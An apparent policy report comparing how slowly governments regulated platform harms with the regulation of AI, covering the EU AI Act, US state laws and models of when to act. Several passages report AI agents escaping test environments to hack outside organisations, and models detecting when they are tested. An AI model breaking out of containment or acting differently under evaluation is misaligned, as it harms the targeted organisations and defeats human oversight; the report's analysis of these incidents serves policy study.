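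The EU took 37 months to pass the Act and about 7 to postpone part of it. A fixed deadline pushed lawmakers to act quickly, as it had with California's privacy law, but this time it helped companies that wanted more time. The delay is defensible because a duty is hard to follow without a standard, and the EU had postponed its rules on algorithmic trading for a similar reason. The amending law also shortened one planned grace period, giving providers of systems already on the market three months instead of six, until 2 December 2026, to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content.

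People affected by high-risk systems face a long wait for the AI Act's duties to apply. The Dutch tax authority had used software that treated foreign nationality as a sign of possible fraud when checking childcare benefit claims. In a July 2020 report, the Dutch privacy regulator found this unlawful and discriminatory. Under the new timetable, the AI Act's duties for welfare systems start 88 months after that finding. The regulator could already act under the GDPR, and it fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021, 16 months after its report.

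The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Commission's AI Office can now demand information and, if that isn't enough, evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. Since the same date, chatbots have had to tell people that they are not human, and deepfakes have had to carry a label. National authorities enforce many of these duties, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) warns that member states still have to designate these authorities properly and give them enough resources.

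### AI agents that broke into other organisations

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in a cybersecurity test had escaped their restricted environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had reported the break-in the week before without knowing who was behind it (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Anthropic then searched the records of its own tests and announced on 30 July that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations since April.

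Secrecy caused little delay in these cases. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents became public within about four months, compared with 18 months for Meta's slides on teenagers. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that OpenAI and Anthropic also told the European Commission before they told the public. But Anthropic found its incidents only because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to check its logs, so a company that never checks could remain unaware of its own incidents for much longer.

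The Commission was already talking to both companies on 31 July, two days before it gained its enforcement powers. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reports that by 26 August the Commission had sent formal questions to more than 30 AI companies, its first regulatory move under the Act. According to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), a spokesman said the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright, so they weren't all about the break-ins.

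By mid-October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic specifically how they contain and test their models, because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Recognition took less than three months from OpenAI's disclosure. Formal investigations could open in December or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). In early December the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' answers.

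The EU had a relevant law before the harm occurred, which was rarely the case with the platforms. The Act requires providers of the most advanced models to address the risk of AI acting outside human control. It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research, and some lawyers argue that this exemption includes testing. Stanciuc reports that others see a failure to assess risk, for which fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the case as a test of how far the Act extends.

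The first fine under the Digital Services Act came 27 months after its duties began for the largest platforms. At the same pace, the first fine under the AI Act would come in late 2028. This estimate rests on only one precedent, and companies could avoid a fine by offering binding commitments.

In the United States, members of Congress demanded testimony and stricter oversight, according to the OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026). The main federal measure, an executive order of June 2026, predates the disclosures. It set up a voluntary scheme in which the government can test the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, according to PYMNTS's *White House Tests AI Hackers, Skips Open Models*. Officials have some influence even without a binding rule. OpenAI delayed the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request,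 Fatimah reports, and GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models in the Hugging Face break-in.

### American state laws and attempts to override them

California has a binding law on the most advanced models. Its governor vetoed a first version in September 2024 and signed a narrower one a year later. Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days. They may not have to report the summer's break-ins, because the law defines incidents mainly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk, which hacking a company usually doesn't involve. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025.

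In May 2024, Colorado passed the first broad state law against discrimination by AI systems. By August 2025, its legislature had postponed the law's start date from February to June 2026.

The federal government soon began trying to override such laws. In May 2025, a year after Colorado acted, the House passed a bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove that provision. In a December executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them.

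An executive order can't repeal a state law, so companies still have to comply unless a court or Congress decides otherwise. States also kept legislating after the House vote, and California passed its chatbot law and its law on advanced models that autumn. The argument over federal pre-emption of AI laws started when only a few states had passed any, unlike the argument over privacy laws. If the states lose, residents could therefore be left with neither a state rule nor a federal one.

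### AI compared with the platforms

The table shows the time from the first public warning or official finding about each AI harm to the first binding response of the kind named. Cases still without such a response are measured up to 5 December 2026. The two EU deepfake figures are rougher than the rest because they start from American press reports, which we used because the videos and software were available everywhere online.

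| Harm and place | Evidence | Adopted | Months to adoption | Months to duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's use of personal data, Italy | Mar 2023 | Mar 2023 (order) | under 1 (10 days) | under 1 |
| Companion chatbots, New York | Oct 2024 | May 2025 | 6 | 12 |
| Chatbots and minors, California | Oct 2024 | Oct 2025 | 11 | 14 |
| Sexual deepfakes, Virginia | Dec 2017 | Mar 2019 | 15 | 18 |
| Biased fraud checks, Netherlands | July 2020 | Dec 2021 (fine) | 16 | – |
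| Sharing of sexual deepfakes, EU | Dec 2017 | May 2024 | 77 | 114 (due June 2027) |
| "Undressing" software, EU | June 2019 | June 2026 | 84 | 89 |
| Sexual deepfakes, US | Dec 2017 | May 2025 | 89 | 101 (platforms) |
| Break-ins by AI agents, EU | July 2026 | – | open, over 4 | open |
| Break-ins by AI agents, US | July 2026 | – | open, over 4 | open |

Five of the eight binding responses to AI harms came within two years, compared with seven of the 27 in the platform cases. The Italian and Dutch cases skew this comparison in AI's favor, because both used the GDPR and the platform count excluded such cases. Without them, three of the six AI responses came within two years. All three are US state laws, and California's 2002 data breach law shows that a state could act just as quickly then.

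Most of the AI harms are also too recent to have had a slow response. Sexual deepfakes are the only AI harm in the table old enough to have had a very long lag. The United States and the EU both took more than six years to respond to them, longer than the 65-month median for all the platform cases.

Officials seem to recognize AI harms faster than they recognized platform harms. They were discussing the agent break-ins within days, whereas official recognition took 52 months in the Myanmar case. AI companies also disclosed these incidents themselves. But the time between a law's adoption and its application has not shrunk. The AI Act's high-risk duties will start 41 months after its adoption, while the GDPR's duties started after 25 months.

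Enforcement has barely begun. The European Commission has issued no fines under the AI Act, the ban on undressing software is days old, and the Grok investigation is still open. In the United States, platforms have had a legal duty to remove sexual deepfakes since May, but the only publicly known steps against them are letters.

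## Whether the platform record tells us anything about AI

People who cite the platforms as a warning about AI usually reason roughly like this:

1. Governments took years to respond to most platform harms.
2. AI changes faster than the platforms did.
3. The worst AI harms may be impossible to undo.
4. Governments will therefore respond to AI too late.

The claim that regulators were slow to respond to platform harms is broadly right, since the median wait for a binding response was 65 months, including open cases. But concluding that they will respond too late to AI requires two more assumptions that people rarely state. The first is that governments will be as slow with AI as they were with platforms. The second is that this lag will be longer than the warning time, which is the period between the first evidence of a harm and the point when a response can no longer prevent the worst of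 it. Even a 35-day lag is far too long for a harm that happens in an afternoon, though five years may be tolerable if the harm builds up over twenty.

### Will governments be as slow again?

One reason to expect the same delays with AI is that the industry resembles social media. In *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI*, published on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders list five features of social media that they also see in AI: advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in and monopoly. They predicted that AI companies would face pressure to put advertisements into chatbot conversations, where users would struggle to tell a good answer from a paid one.

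Appel (2024) noted in *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* that the leading AI companies mostly relied on subscriptions, which at the end of 2024 still distinguished them from ad-funded social media platforms. OpenAI has since started showing advertisements to some ChatGPT users, according to Belli (2026) in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, so the comparison is now stronger in this respect.

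Schneier and Sanders nevertheless think it is "not too late", because this time people know what is coming. Legislators in New York and California passed their chatbot laws within a year of the first lawsuit, which gives this view some support. But knowing about a problem has often not been enough. For example, the US has gone half a century without a general privacy law.

In *On moving fast and breaking things . . . again*, Napoli and Adi blame the failures of social media governance on other causes, including putting innovation first, too much faith in self-regulation and the lack of a dedicated regulator. The American history of online tracking fits the point about self-regulation well. The case for a dedicated regulator is weaker. Trading had one and got the quickest response of the four fields, but that regulator has left its ban on flash orders unfinished since 2009.

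Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine-learning ethics team in 2017, is more worried about evidence. Social media companies voluntarily gave outside researchers access to their data, then restricted it. Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers in 2021, Twitter ended free access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed its monitoring tool CrowdTangle in 2024. Chatbots are even harder to study from outside because only the user and the company can see a conversation. If Belli is right, researchers may not document some chatbot harms until years after they begin. Measures of regulatory lag would not include that delay, because they start counting when the evidence appears.

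Chat logs disclosed in lawsuits fill only part of this gap, because they reveal individual tragedies but not how common such tragedies are.

### Old laws and "regulatory debt"

A common reply to the pessimists is that governments can regulate AI partly with the powers and rules they already have. CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking*, by Michael Frank, describes US regulators applying their existing powers to AI instead of waiting for new laws. In *The Value of Waiting*, an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2025) counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI.

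A count like that doesn't measure how much the documents require of anyone. Frank also points to a serious gap in American law, which has never settled when a software maker is liable for physical harm. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian, prosecutors charged the person behind the wheel but not the company, although its software had failed to classify the victim as a pedestrian.

In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) see the reliance on old laws as part of the problem. They adapt the programming term "technical debt," which describes quick fixes that make every later change to the software harder. Regulatory debt builds up when a government stretches laws written for other industries instead of passing suitable ones. AI companies train their models on data from the web and from data brokers, and people reach those models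 through search engines and app stores. Congress has not written specific rules for most of these markets, so a law covering only a few AI developers would leave much of the problem in place.

In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The department lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal negotiations. The episode supports both sides, because officials could act against an AI company without a new statute but did not create a lasting rule.

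The platform cases also offer some support for each side. Regulators took a median of 43 months to respond when they used existing powers and 77 months when they needed a new law, so old laws do seem to save time. If the debt compounded as Ramzanali and Lenhart suggest, responses should have slowed over the decades. The cases show no such trend, although few are early enough to test it. The best evidence for their view is the dispute over federal preemption of state privacy laws, which grew harder to settle while Congress waited.

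### How much AI could change during a lag

Something that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) over a lag of L months. The United States took 31 months to pass a children's privacy law after the first public warning. In that time, something that doubles every nine months would grow about 11-fold, and something that doubles every three months would grow about 1,300-fold.

Both rates come from real measurements. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown at the slower rate since 2024. The faster rate comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tested how efficiently AI models choose experiments in AI research.

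In one test, a model decides which experiments to run on eight research tasks, and a fixed coding agent carries them out. The score compares the computing time the model needs with the time the best human expert needed to get the same result. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the expert. Among leading models, this efficiency has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of the models' final results, ignoring computing time, has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period.

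| Lag | Doubling every 14.6 months | Every 9 months | Every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months (New York's chatbot law) | 1.3-fold | 1.6-fold | 4-fold |
| 31 months (US children's privacy law) | 4-fold | 11-fold | 1,300-fold |
| 65 months (median of all platform cases) | 22-fold | 150-fold | 3.3 million-fold |

A faster response matters most when growth is fast, because halving the lag reduces the growth factor over that lag to its square root. With a doubling time of three months, shortening the lag from 31 months to 15.5 would reduce growth during it from about 1,300-fold to 36-fold.

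These numbers are not forecasts of harm. Chip sales measure an input, and efficient experiments may lead to a better medical tool as easily as to a dangerous one. Some AI harms need very little computing power. People made the first sexual deepfakes with free software in 2017, and the harm spread because others could copy the software, not because chips had improved.

The fast trend is also a poor basis for extrapolation. It covers less than a year, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a doubling every 1.7 months to one every 5 months. Over 31 months, those rates would produce roughly 300,000-fold and 74-fold growth. The central estimate implies a model 1,300 times as efficient as Opus 5.5, which would match 40 hours of an expert's computing time in under a minute, but many experiments can't be that short.

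Early platform growth is a useful check on the claim that AI is unusually fast. US spending on internet advertising grew about 17-fold between 1996 and 1999, doubling about every nine months, the same rate as AI chips. ITIF's *Will AI Regulation “Avoid Past Mistakes” or Just Make Different Ones?* reports that MySpace had 1 million monthly users in 2004 and Facebook had 1 billion in 2012, which implies that the largest social media audience doubled roughly every ten months. Neither boom continued at that pace. Another three years of the late-1990s trend would have taken internet advertising to about $79 billion in 2002, but after the dot-com crash it was about $6 billion.

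AI isn't clearly growing faster than the platforms did at a similar stage, but it may be gaining new abilities more quickly. Facebook had far more users in 2012 than in 2008 but was still recognisably the same kind of product.

### Eight months of hacking tests

The clearest dated example of that kind of change comes from the AI Security Institute, a British government research body that tests whether AI models can break into simulated company networks. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, and that the institute thinks hacking ability increasingly emerges as a by-product of general improvements. A regulator therefore can't rely on spotting companies that set out to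 build that ability.

On 1 December the institute published results from a much harder network, Zero Energy. Its engineers had reviewed the design for security and had not deliberately included a way in, according to the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

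The test was easier than a real attack because the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The two networks have no common scale, so nobody can calculate a growth rate from the results. Still, within eight months AI models went from sometimes beating a weakly defended network to always beating a hardened one. Only two of the 27 completed regulatory responses to platform harms took eight months or less.

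Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to reassess their resilience, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), published the next day. This official recognition came quickly, but the advice is not binding.

The institute has had trouble measuring the trend. It estimates the longest hacking task a model can reliably complete, measured by how long the task would take a person. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised that to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Newer models then exceeded the revised trend. Over 31 months, the first estimate implies 15-fold growth and the second 97-fold. If specialists' forecasts can change that much in three months, legislators can't plan around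 any one of them.

### Slow adoption as a source of time

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think most of these measurements track the wrong thing. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) distinguishes between inventing AI methods, developing products, and adopting those products. A better model can appear suddenly, but a hospital or factory then has to change how people work. Electric power took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures because owners had to redesign their factories around it. In August 2024, 40% of US adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

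"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that adoption will be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Most of the roughly 50 systems it covers for predicting people's behaviour, such as who will commit a crime, still used simple, decades-old statistical methods. There is good reason for caution. A tool from the medical software company Epic did well in internal tests at predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One clue it had learned to use was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

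If this is right, governments have decades to respond to job losses or to AI in medicine, which is longer than nearly every lag in the platform record. But they may not use that time. Social media also took years to reach most teenagers, and Britain still didn't pass its Online Safety Act until 19 years after Facebook's launch.

Narayanan and Kapoor give the trading pauses introduced after the Flash Crash as an example of regulation following a new danger. The pauses were a success, but they were also the quickest of the 27 responses. The same crash led to the audit trail, which took 14 years to complete.

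Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is weakest for deliberate misuse, as they accept. Derek Thompson, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), agreed with them about jobs but not about risks such as cyberattacks. In their reply, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they conceded that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. Their case on misuse depends on whether defenders can keep up, and they acknowledge that the US government has done little to help defenders.

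Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that AI's risks come mainly from deploying systems, not developing them. But the AI agents that broke into other organisations in 2026 did so during companies' own tests, so slow adoption would not have prevented the break-ins.

In 2025, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were roughly 6 to 10 months behind the best models in some hacking abilities, according to the AI Security Institute. The gap later narrowed, although the institute cautioned that this didn't show whether open models would match the most recent jumps. A government that wants to act while only a few companies have a capability may therefore have less than a year. Four of the 27 platform responses took ten months or less.

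### The value of waiting

Rinehart argues that governments shouldn't try to close the gap at all, and bases this on the idea of a real option from finance. If a company can build a factory now or later, the option to wait is valuable because the company can first learn whether the factory is worth building. Similarly, a regulator that waits can still write a better rule once it knows where the problems are.

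Keeping the option to regulate later is worthwhile only if waiting brings new information and the regulator can still act afterwards. American privacy policy often met neither condition. California's Delete Act closely resembles what the FTC had proposed nine years earlier, so legislators don't seem to have learned much about the design by waiting. And in 2000, the FTC wanted a law that only Congress could pass.

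ITIF, a technology policy think tank, doubts that regulating social media sooner would have made the internet better, because people disagreed, and still disagree, about what better means. Some wanted platforms to remove more posts, and others wanted them to remove fewer. Even an agreed goal can lead to a bad rule, as with the European consent rule that filled websites with pop-ups designed to make refusal difficult.

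This is a good reason to be careful about regulating speech. It is a weaker reason for caution on privacy, where ITIF itself says Congress should have passed a national law "years ago". The think tank also treats premature regulation as the serious mistake, and gives less weight to the risk that society adopts a technology too early and can't abandon it.

### Two models of when to act

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies the logic of waiting to the technology instead of the regulation. It models an economy in which each sector can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some sectors that have adopted it can't switch back, and the damage grows with the technology's power.

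In simplified form, a planner acting for society should adopt the technology in a sector only when

gain from using it this year > μ × λ × η × (future losses if the sector is stuck with it)

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is the disastrous kind, λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would occur if it is, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. In the paper's example, μ starts at 20%, λ is 5% and η is 50%, so the multiplier is 0.5%. A sector that might lose 1,000 units in the long run should adopt the technology only if it gains more than 5 units this year.

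Each year without a disaster makes the planner a little more confident, so adoption starts slowly and speeds up. With these settings, it takes about 40 years to reach every sector if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. Faster progress leads to slower adoption because a more powerful technology does more damage if it goes wrong. Also, when most of the benefits lie far in the future, a short delay gives up few of them.

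The planner also learns slowly. Regulators took a median of 65 months to respond to platform harms. If that long passed without an AI catastrophe, the planner's estimate of the risk would fall only from 20% to 16%, so the absence of a catastrophe would be weak evidence that AI is safe.

The exact numbers are not very reliable. Acemoglu and Lensman stress that nobody knows the right values, and they got their 20% figure by doubling a survey estimate of existential risk. The result about faster progress also reverses if the possible damage is small compared with the benefits. The most doubtful assumption is probably that society learns at the same rate however little it uses the technology. If people learn mainly by using it, a long delay in adopting it wastes time.

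*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) starts from the premise that people learn about an algorithm's risks by using it. Its model has two periods and one developer, who is more optimistic about the risks than the rest of society. The developer can release an algorithm to everyone or first try it on a limited group. Even a small trial has a fair chance of revealing any harm, and a larger one has a better chance but exposes more people.

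The developer releases more widely than is best for society because it counts only its own share of the harm, rather than the harm to every household. Making developers pay for the damage, the usual remedy, fails in this model because an optimistic developer doesn't expect to pay much. A tax set in advance would have to depend on what the developer really believes, and developers could get a lower rate by pretending to be more worried than they are.

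The best policy is therefore to allow full release immediately when uncertainty is low and to require a limited trial when it is high, after which the regulator approves or withdraws the algorithm. If a release can never be reversed, the model no longer includes trials, and the regulator should allow only algorithms whose expected benefits already exceed their expected harms. This rule may be too strict, since a small irreversible trial could still prevent a much larger mistake.

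Guerreiro and colleagues also summarise work by the economist Joshua Gans, who found that learning through use can justify faster adoption if society can reverse it. Acemoglu and Gans thus disagree largely about two factual questions, how much people learn from using AI and how easily they can stop.

Both models described here assume that the planner or regulator acts as soon as bad news arrives. In the platform cases, harms that governments could have stopped often continued for years, and for the people affected during that time they were in effect irreversible. Adding a realistic lag to either model would generally strengthen the case for caution before release, although a regulator that is slow to approve safe products would also do harm.

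### Which AI harms resemble platform harms

Appel compares generative AI with social media on 21 features, and they share 12. Both record what users do, adapt to each person and hide how their algorithms make decisions. Appel concludes that most of the differences are in degree, which seems right for the content chatbots produce.

The platform record is therefore a fair guide to AI harms such as chatbots that encourage self-harm, advertisements based on private conversations, sexual deepfakes and biased decisions about benefits. These harms affect people one at a time and leave victims who can complain. A late law can't help those already harmed, some of them permanently, but it can still protect others, so delay mostly means that more people suffer than necessary. The experience with deepfakes suggests that Congress and the EU can be as slow with AI as they were with the platforms.

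Cyberattacks by AI agents have less in common with social media. Their closest precedent is algorithmic trading, where software also acted faster than people could follow. But the regulators of 2010 had advantages that AI regulators lack. The exchanges and FINRA could pause trading in a stock across the whole market, and the exchanges cancelled the worst trades of the Flash Crash afterwards. Nobody can pause a model that people have already downloaded or undo the theft of medical records.

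We can learn least from the platform record about harms whose first occurrence could be a catastrophe, such as an AI-assisted biological attack or a system that permanently escapes human control. The platform lags are all measured from a documented harm or a specific warning about an existing practice. If governments wait for the same kind of evidence of these harms, even a response as fast as the 35-day one in 2010 would come after the disaster. To prevent it, they would have to act on test results, near misses or theory, and the platform cases include few examples of that. Illinois's early biometric law comes closest, but it was a reaction to a company's bankruptcy.

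## What can be prepared in advance to shorten the lag, and what haste costs

Governments that act on test results and near misses will sometimes respond to a false alarm, but if they wait for proof, they may respond too late. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this the "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which reviews the science of AI risks to inform governments but recommends no policies.

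The dilemma is sharp for AI because new models appear faster than researchers can study the effects of old ones. Tests before release are also a poor guide to what happens afterwards. Bengio and colleagues cite a medical study in which models with good test scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. A rule made too early may lock in a useless measure. But a sudden jump in capabilities could make some risks impossible to reduce by the time strong evidence arrives, according to the previous edition of their report, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

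Preparation doesn't remove the dilemma, but it can bring the evidence sooner and make an early mistake cheaper to undo.

### Demands for more proof

Industries have often asked for more evidence in order to delay regulation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes how tobacco companies did this. A 1954 study found a death rate 52% higher among smokers, and the companies' own research confirmed the danger, but they still paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on cigarette packs. Similarly, a 1968 report for the oil companies' trade association linked carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas, but in 1980 the association published a booklet that played down the risk.

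*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that the same tactic appears in debates about AI. It sets a doctor's 1965 testimony on tobacco beside a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing a California AI bill, and invites readers to guess which is which. The resemblance is striking but proves little, because tobacco companies were hiding evidence they already had, whereas opponents of the California bill said that little evidence of catastrophic harm existed.

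High standards of proof can also prevent bad laws. The investor Martin Casado argues that governments should first establish AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. In a 2024 article, 17 researchers wrote that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues object that five of the 17 had company ties that the article did not disclose. Those ties are a good reason to read the article carefully, but they don't refute its argument.

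The two camps disagree less than they appear to. Rishi Bommasani, the first author of the 2024 article, was also a lead writer of the California report, which accepts simulations and historical comparisons as evidence. Casper and colleagues agree that thin evidence can justify postponing limits on what developers may do, but they say it does not justify postponing duties to record and disclose information, because those duties produce the missing evidence.

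### Finding out sooner

Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for policies designed to gather evidence. Governments would set up AI institutes and require developers to register their most advanced systems, report serious incidents, assess risks and let outsiders check the assessments. Courts could compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors. These policies would provide information about products without banning them, much as a nutrition label lists a food's ingredients without restricting them.

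The table counts how many of the 15 goals each jurisdiction had met in February 2025, by Casper and colleagues' scoring.

| Jurisdiction | Met | Partly met | Only proposed | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 9 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| United States | 1 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Brazil | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 |

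The scores are based on laws as written, and most of the EU's duties did not yet apply. They leave out American state laws, such as California's later law on advanced models. Nobody has tested whether a high score leads to a shorter lag.

There is a good argument for requiring every developer to assess and record its risks. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's e-mail about a design flaw can help the other side in court. Under such a requirement, careless developers could no longer protect themselves by leaving risks unrecorded.

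Incident reporting could more directly help officials recognize harms sooner, because they would not have to wait for a journalist or a lawsuit to reveal them. NASA runs a confidential reporting system for the US aviation regulator so that people can report safety problems more freely. For AI, Bommasani and colleagues recommend compulsory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. They would start with a narrow list of harms, because a broad one could bury serious cases under trivial reports.

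They acknowledge that people often fail to report even when reporting is compulsory, as with reactions to vaccines. Reviewing the reports also takes staff and money. A company can report only what it notices. Anthropic discovered its models' break-ins late, which suggests that a reporting duty needs a monitoring duty too. Several governments have introduced reporting rules for AI, but Bengio and colleagues consider them too recent to judge.

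Outside researchers can find harms that companies miss or prefer not to publish, as ProPublica did with Facebook's housing advertisements. AI companies' terms of service often hinder this work because they can prohibit safety research, and researchers who find flaws risk losing their accounts. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates asked companies for a "safe harbour", a promise not to punish research in the public interest.

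The EU has given approved researchers a legal right to request non-public data from the largest platforms, a measure meant to shorten future lags. The detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025, three years after the EU adopted the Digital Services Act, which shows that such preparation can itself take years.

Whistleblowers are a last resort when neither reporting nor research works. Bommasani and colleagues note that many existing protections cover only reports of lawbreaking. An AI company could release a dangerous model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law, so they suggest that legislators consider also protecting good-faith reports of risk. California's 2025 law on advanced models protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers. Such protection might have brought Meta's slides on teenagers to light sooner, but it would not have shortened the years of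 litigation that followed.

### Deciding sooner

Regulators may hesitate to use powers they already have, partly because a permanent rule is hard to withdraw. A temporary rule is less risky to make. A 2012 law lets Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) restrict a financial product for up to 12 months without the usual public consultation.

The FCA first used its power to make temporary rules in August 2014, for bank bonds that can lose all their value if the bank gets into trouble. From 1 October, it barred firms from selling them to most ordinary investors, and permanent rules replaced the temporary ones a year later. The time limit forced the FCA to decide whether the restriction should be permanent.

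A later case went worse. In November 2015, a financial adviser warned the FCA about London Capital & Finance, which sold risky "mini-bonds". The company collapsed in January 2019 with about £237 million of savers' money. The FCA did not use its emergency power until that November, four years after the warning, when it announced a temporary ban on marketing such bonds to the general public.

A temporary ban also depends on the company being able to switch off its service, as OpenAI could with ChatGPT in Italy, so it would do little about models people have already downloaded.

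Preset triggers go further by removing the decision, as stock market circuit breakers do. Liu proposes triggers for workplace robots. In a warehouse, for example, officials would start a review if robots' operating hours rose by more than 20% in a year while workers' hours on the same tasks fell by more than 10%. Further measures could include advance notice to workers and retraining that employers help fund. Liu describes the numbers as illustrations and has not tested them.

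A review on its own would help officials recognize a problem sooner, but it would not speed up their choice of remedy. A stock exchange records every price immediately, but nobody currently collects robots' hours by task, so Liu's triggers would have to wait for a new reporting system. Companies could also adjust their figures to stay just below a threshold.

The EU's AI Act already contains a trigger for extra duties that doesn't require anyone to prove harm. A general-purpose model counts as posing "systemic risk", and comes under those duties, if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. This is a rough measure. Bengio and colleagues note that developers now improve models by using more computing power when the model answers a question, which a training threshold doesn't cover. The Commission can change the threshold without a new act, which should help if it does so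 promptly.

Casper and colleagues defend such thresholds for paperwork duties, where a company included by mistake only has to fill in some unnecessary forms, but this defence is weaker for a ban.

AI companies have written their own triggers, known as if-then commitments. If a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, the company must have stated safeguards in place before releasing it. Twelve companies published or updated such plans in 2025. That year several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. These developers acted before anyone had documented a harm, which platform companies rarely did.

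The weakness is that the same company writes the condition, runs the test and can change both. OpenAI's April 2025 version allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The tests are also becoming less reliable because models increasingly detect when they are being tested, so a dangerous model could be tested without meeting the condition.

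### From adoption to enforcement

Deadlines can speed up the writing of detailed rules, as the one-year limit did for children's privacy in 1998. The AI Act used staged deadlines so that simple duties could apply before complicated ones. Its first bans and its rules on general-purpose models applied on schedule in 2025, although the EU later postponed the high-risk duties.

Review clauses are meant to keep a law from going out of date, but a review can end with no changes, as the FTC's review of the children's privacy rule did in 2006. An expiry date is stronger, because the rule ends if nobody acts. Expiry dates suit temporary restrictions better than basic protections, which could lapse because a legislature was busy or divided.

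Enforcement also needs people who understand the systems. The EU charges the largest platforms an annual fee to pay for supervising them, so the budget doesn't depend entirely on taxpayers. Meta and TikTok challenged the fee, and in September 2025 a court annulled the decisions that set it, because the Commission had used the wrong legal procedure. The court left the fees in place temporarily so the Commission could correct the mistake.

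The evidence that more staff would shorten the lag is weak. British regulators had the data and economists to measure speed races in share trading, but no rule followed. Technical staff probably help most where officials want to act but can't yet prove their case.

### FOSTA, a law that prosecutors hardly used

The US Congress passed FOSTA in response to websites that carried advertisements for sex, some of them for sex with trafficked children. The law made it a crime to run a website with the intent to promote prostitution and removed part of the legal protection that Section 230 gives platforms. The House received the bill in April 2017, and the president signed it on 11 April 2018. The Justice Department had warned before the House vote that applying part of the law to past conduct raised a constitutional problem.

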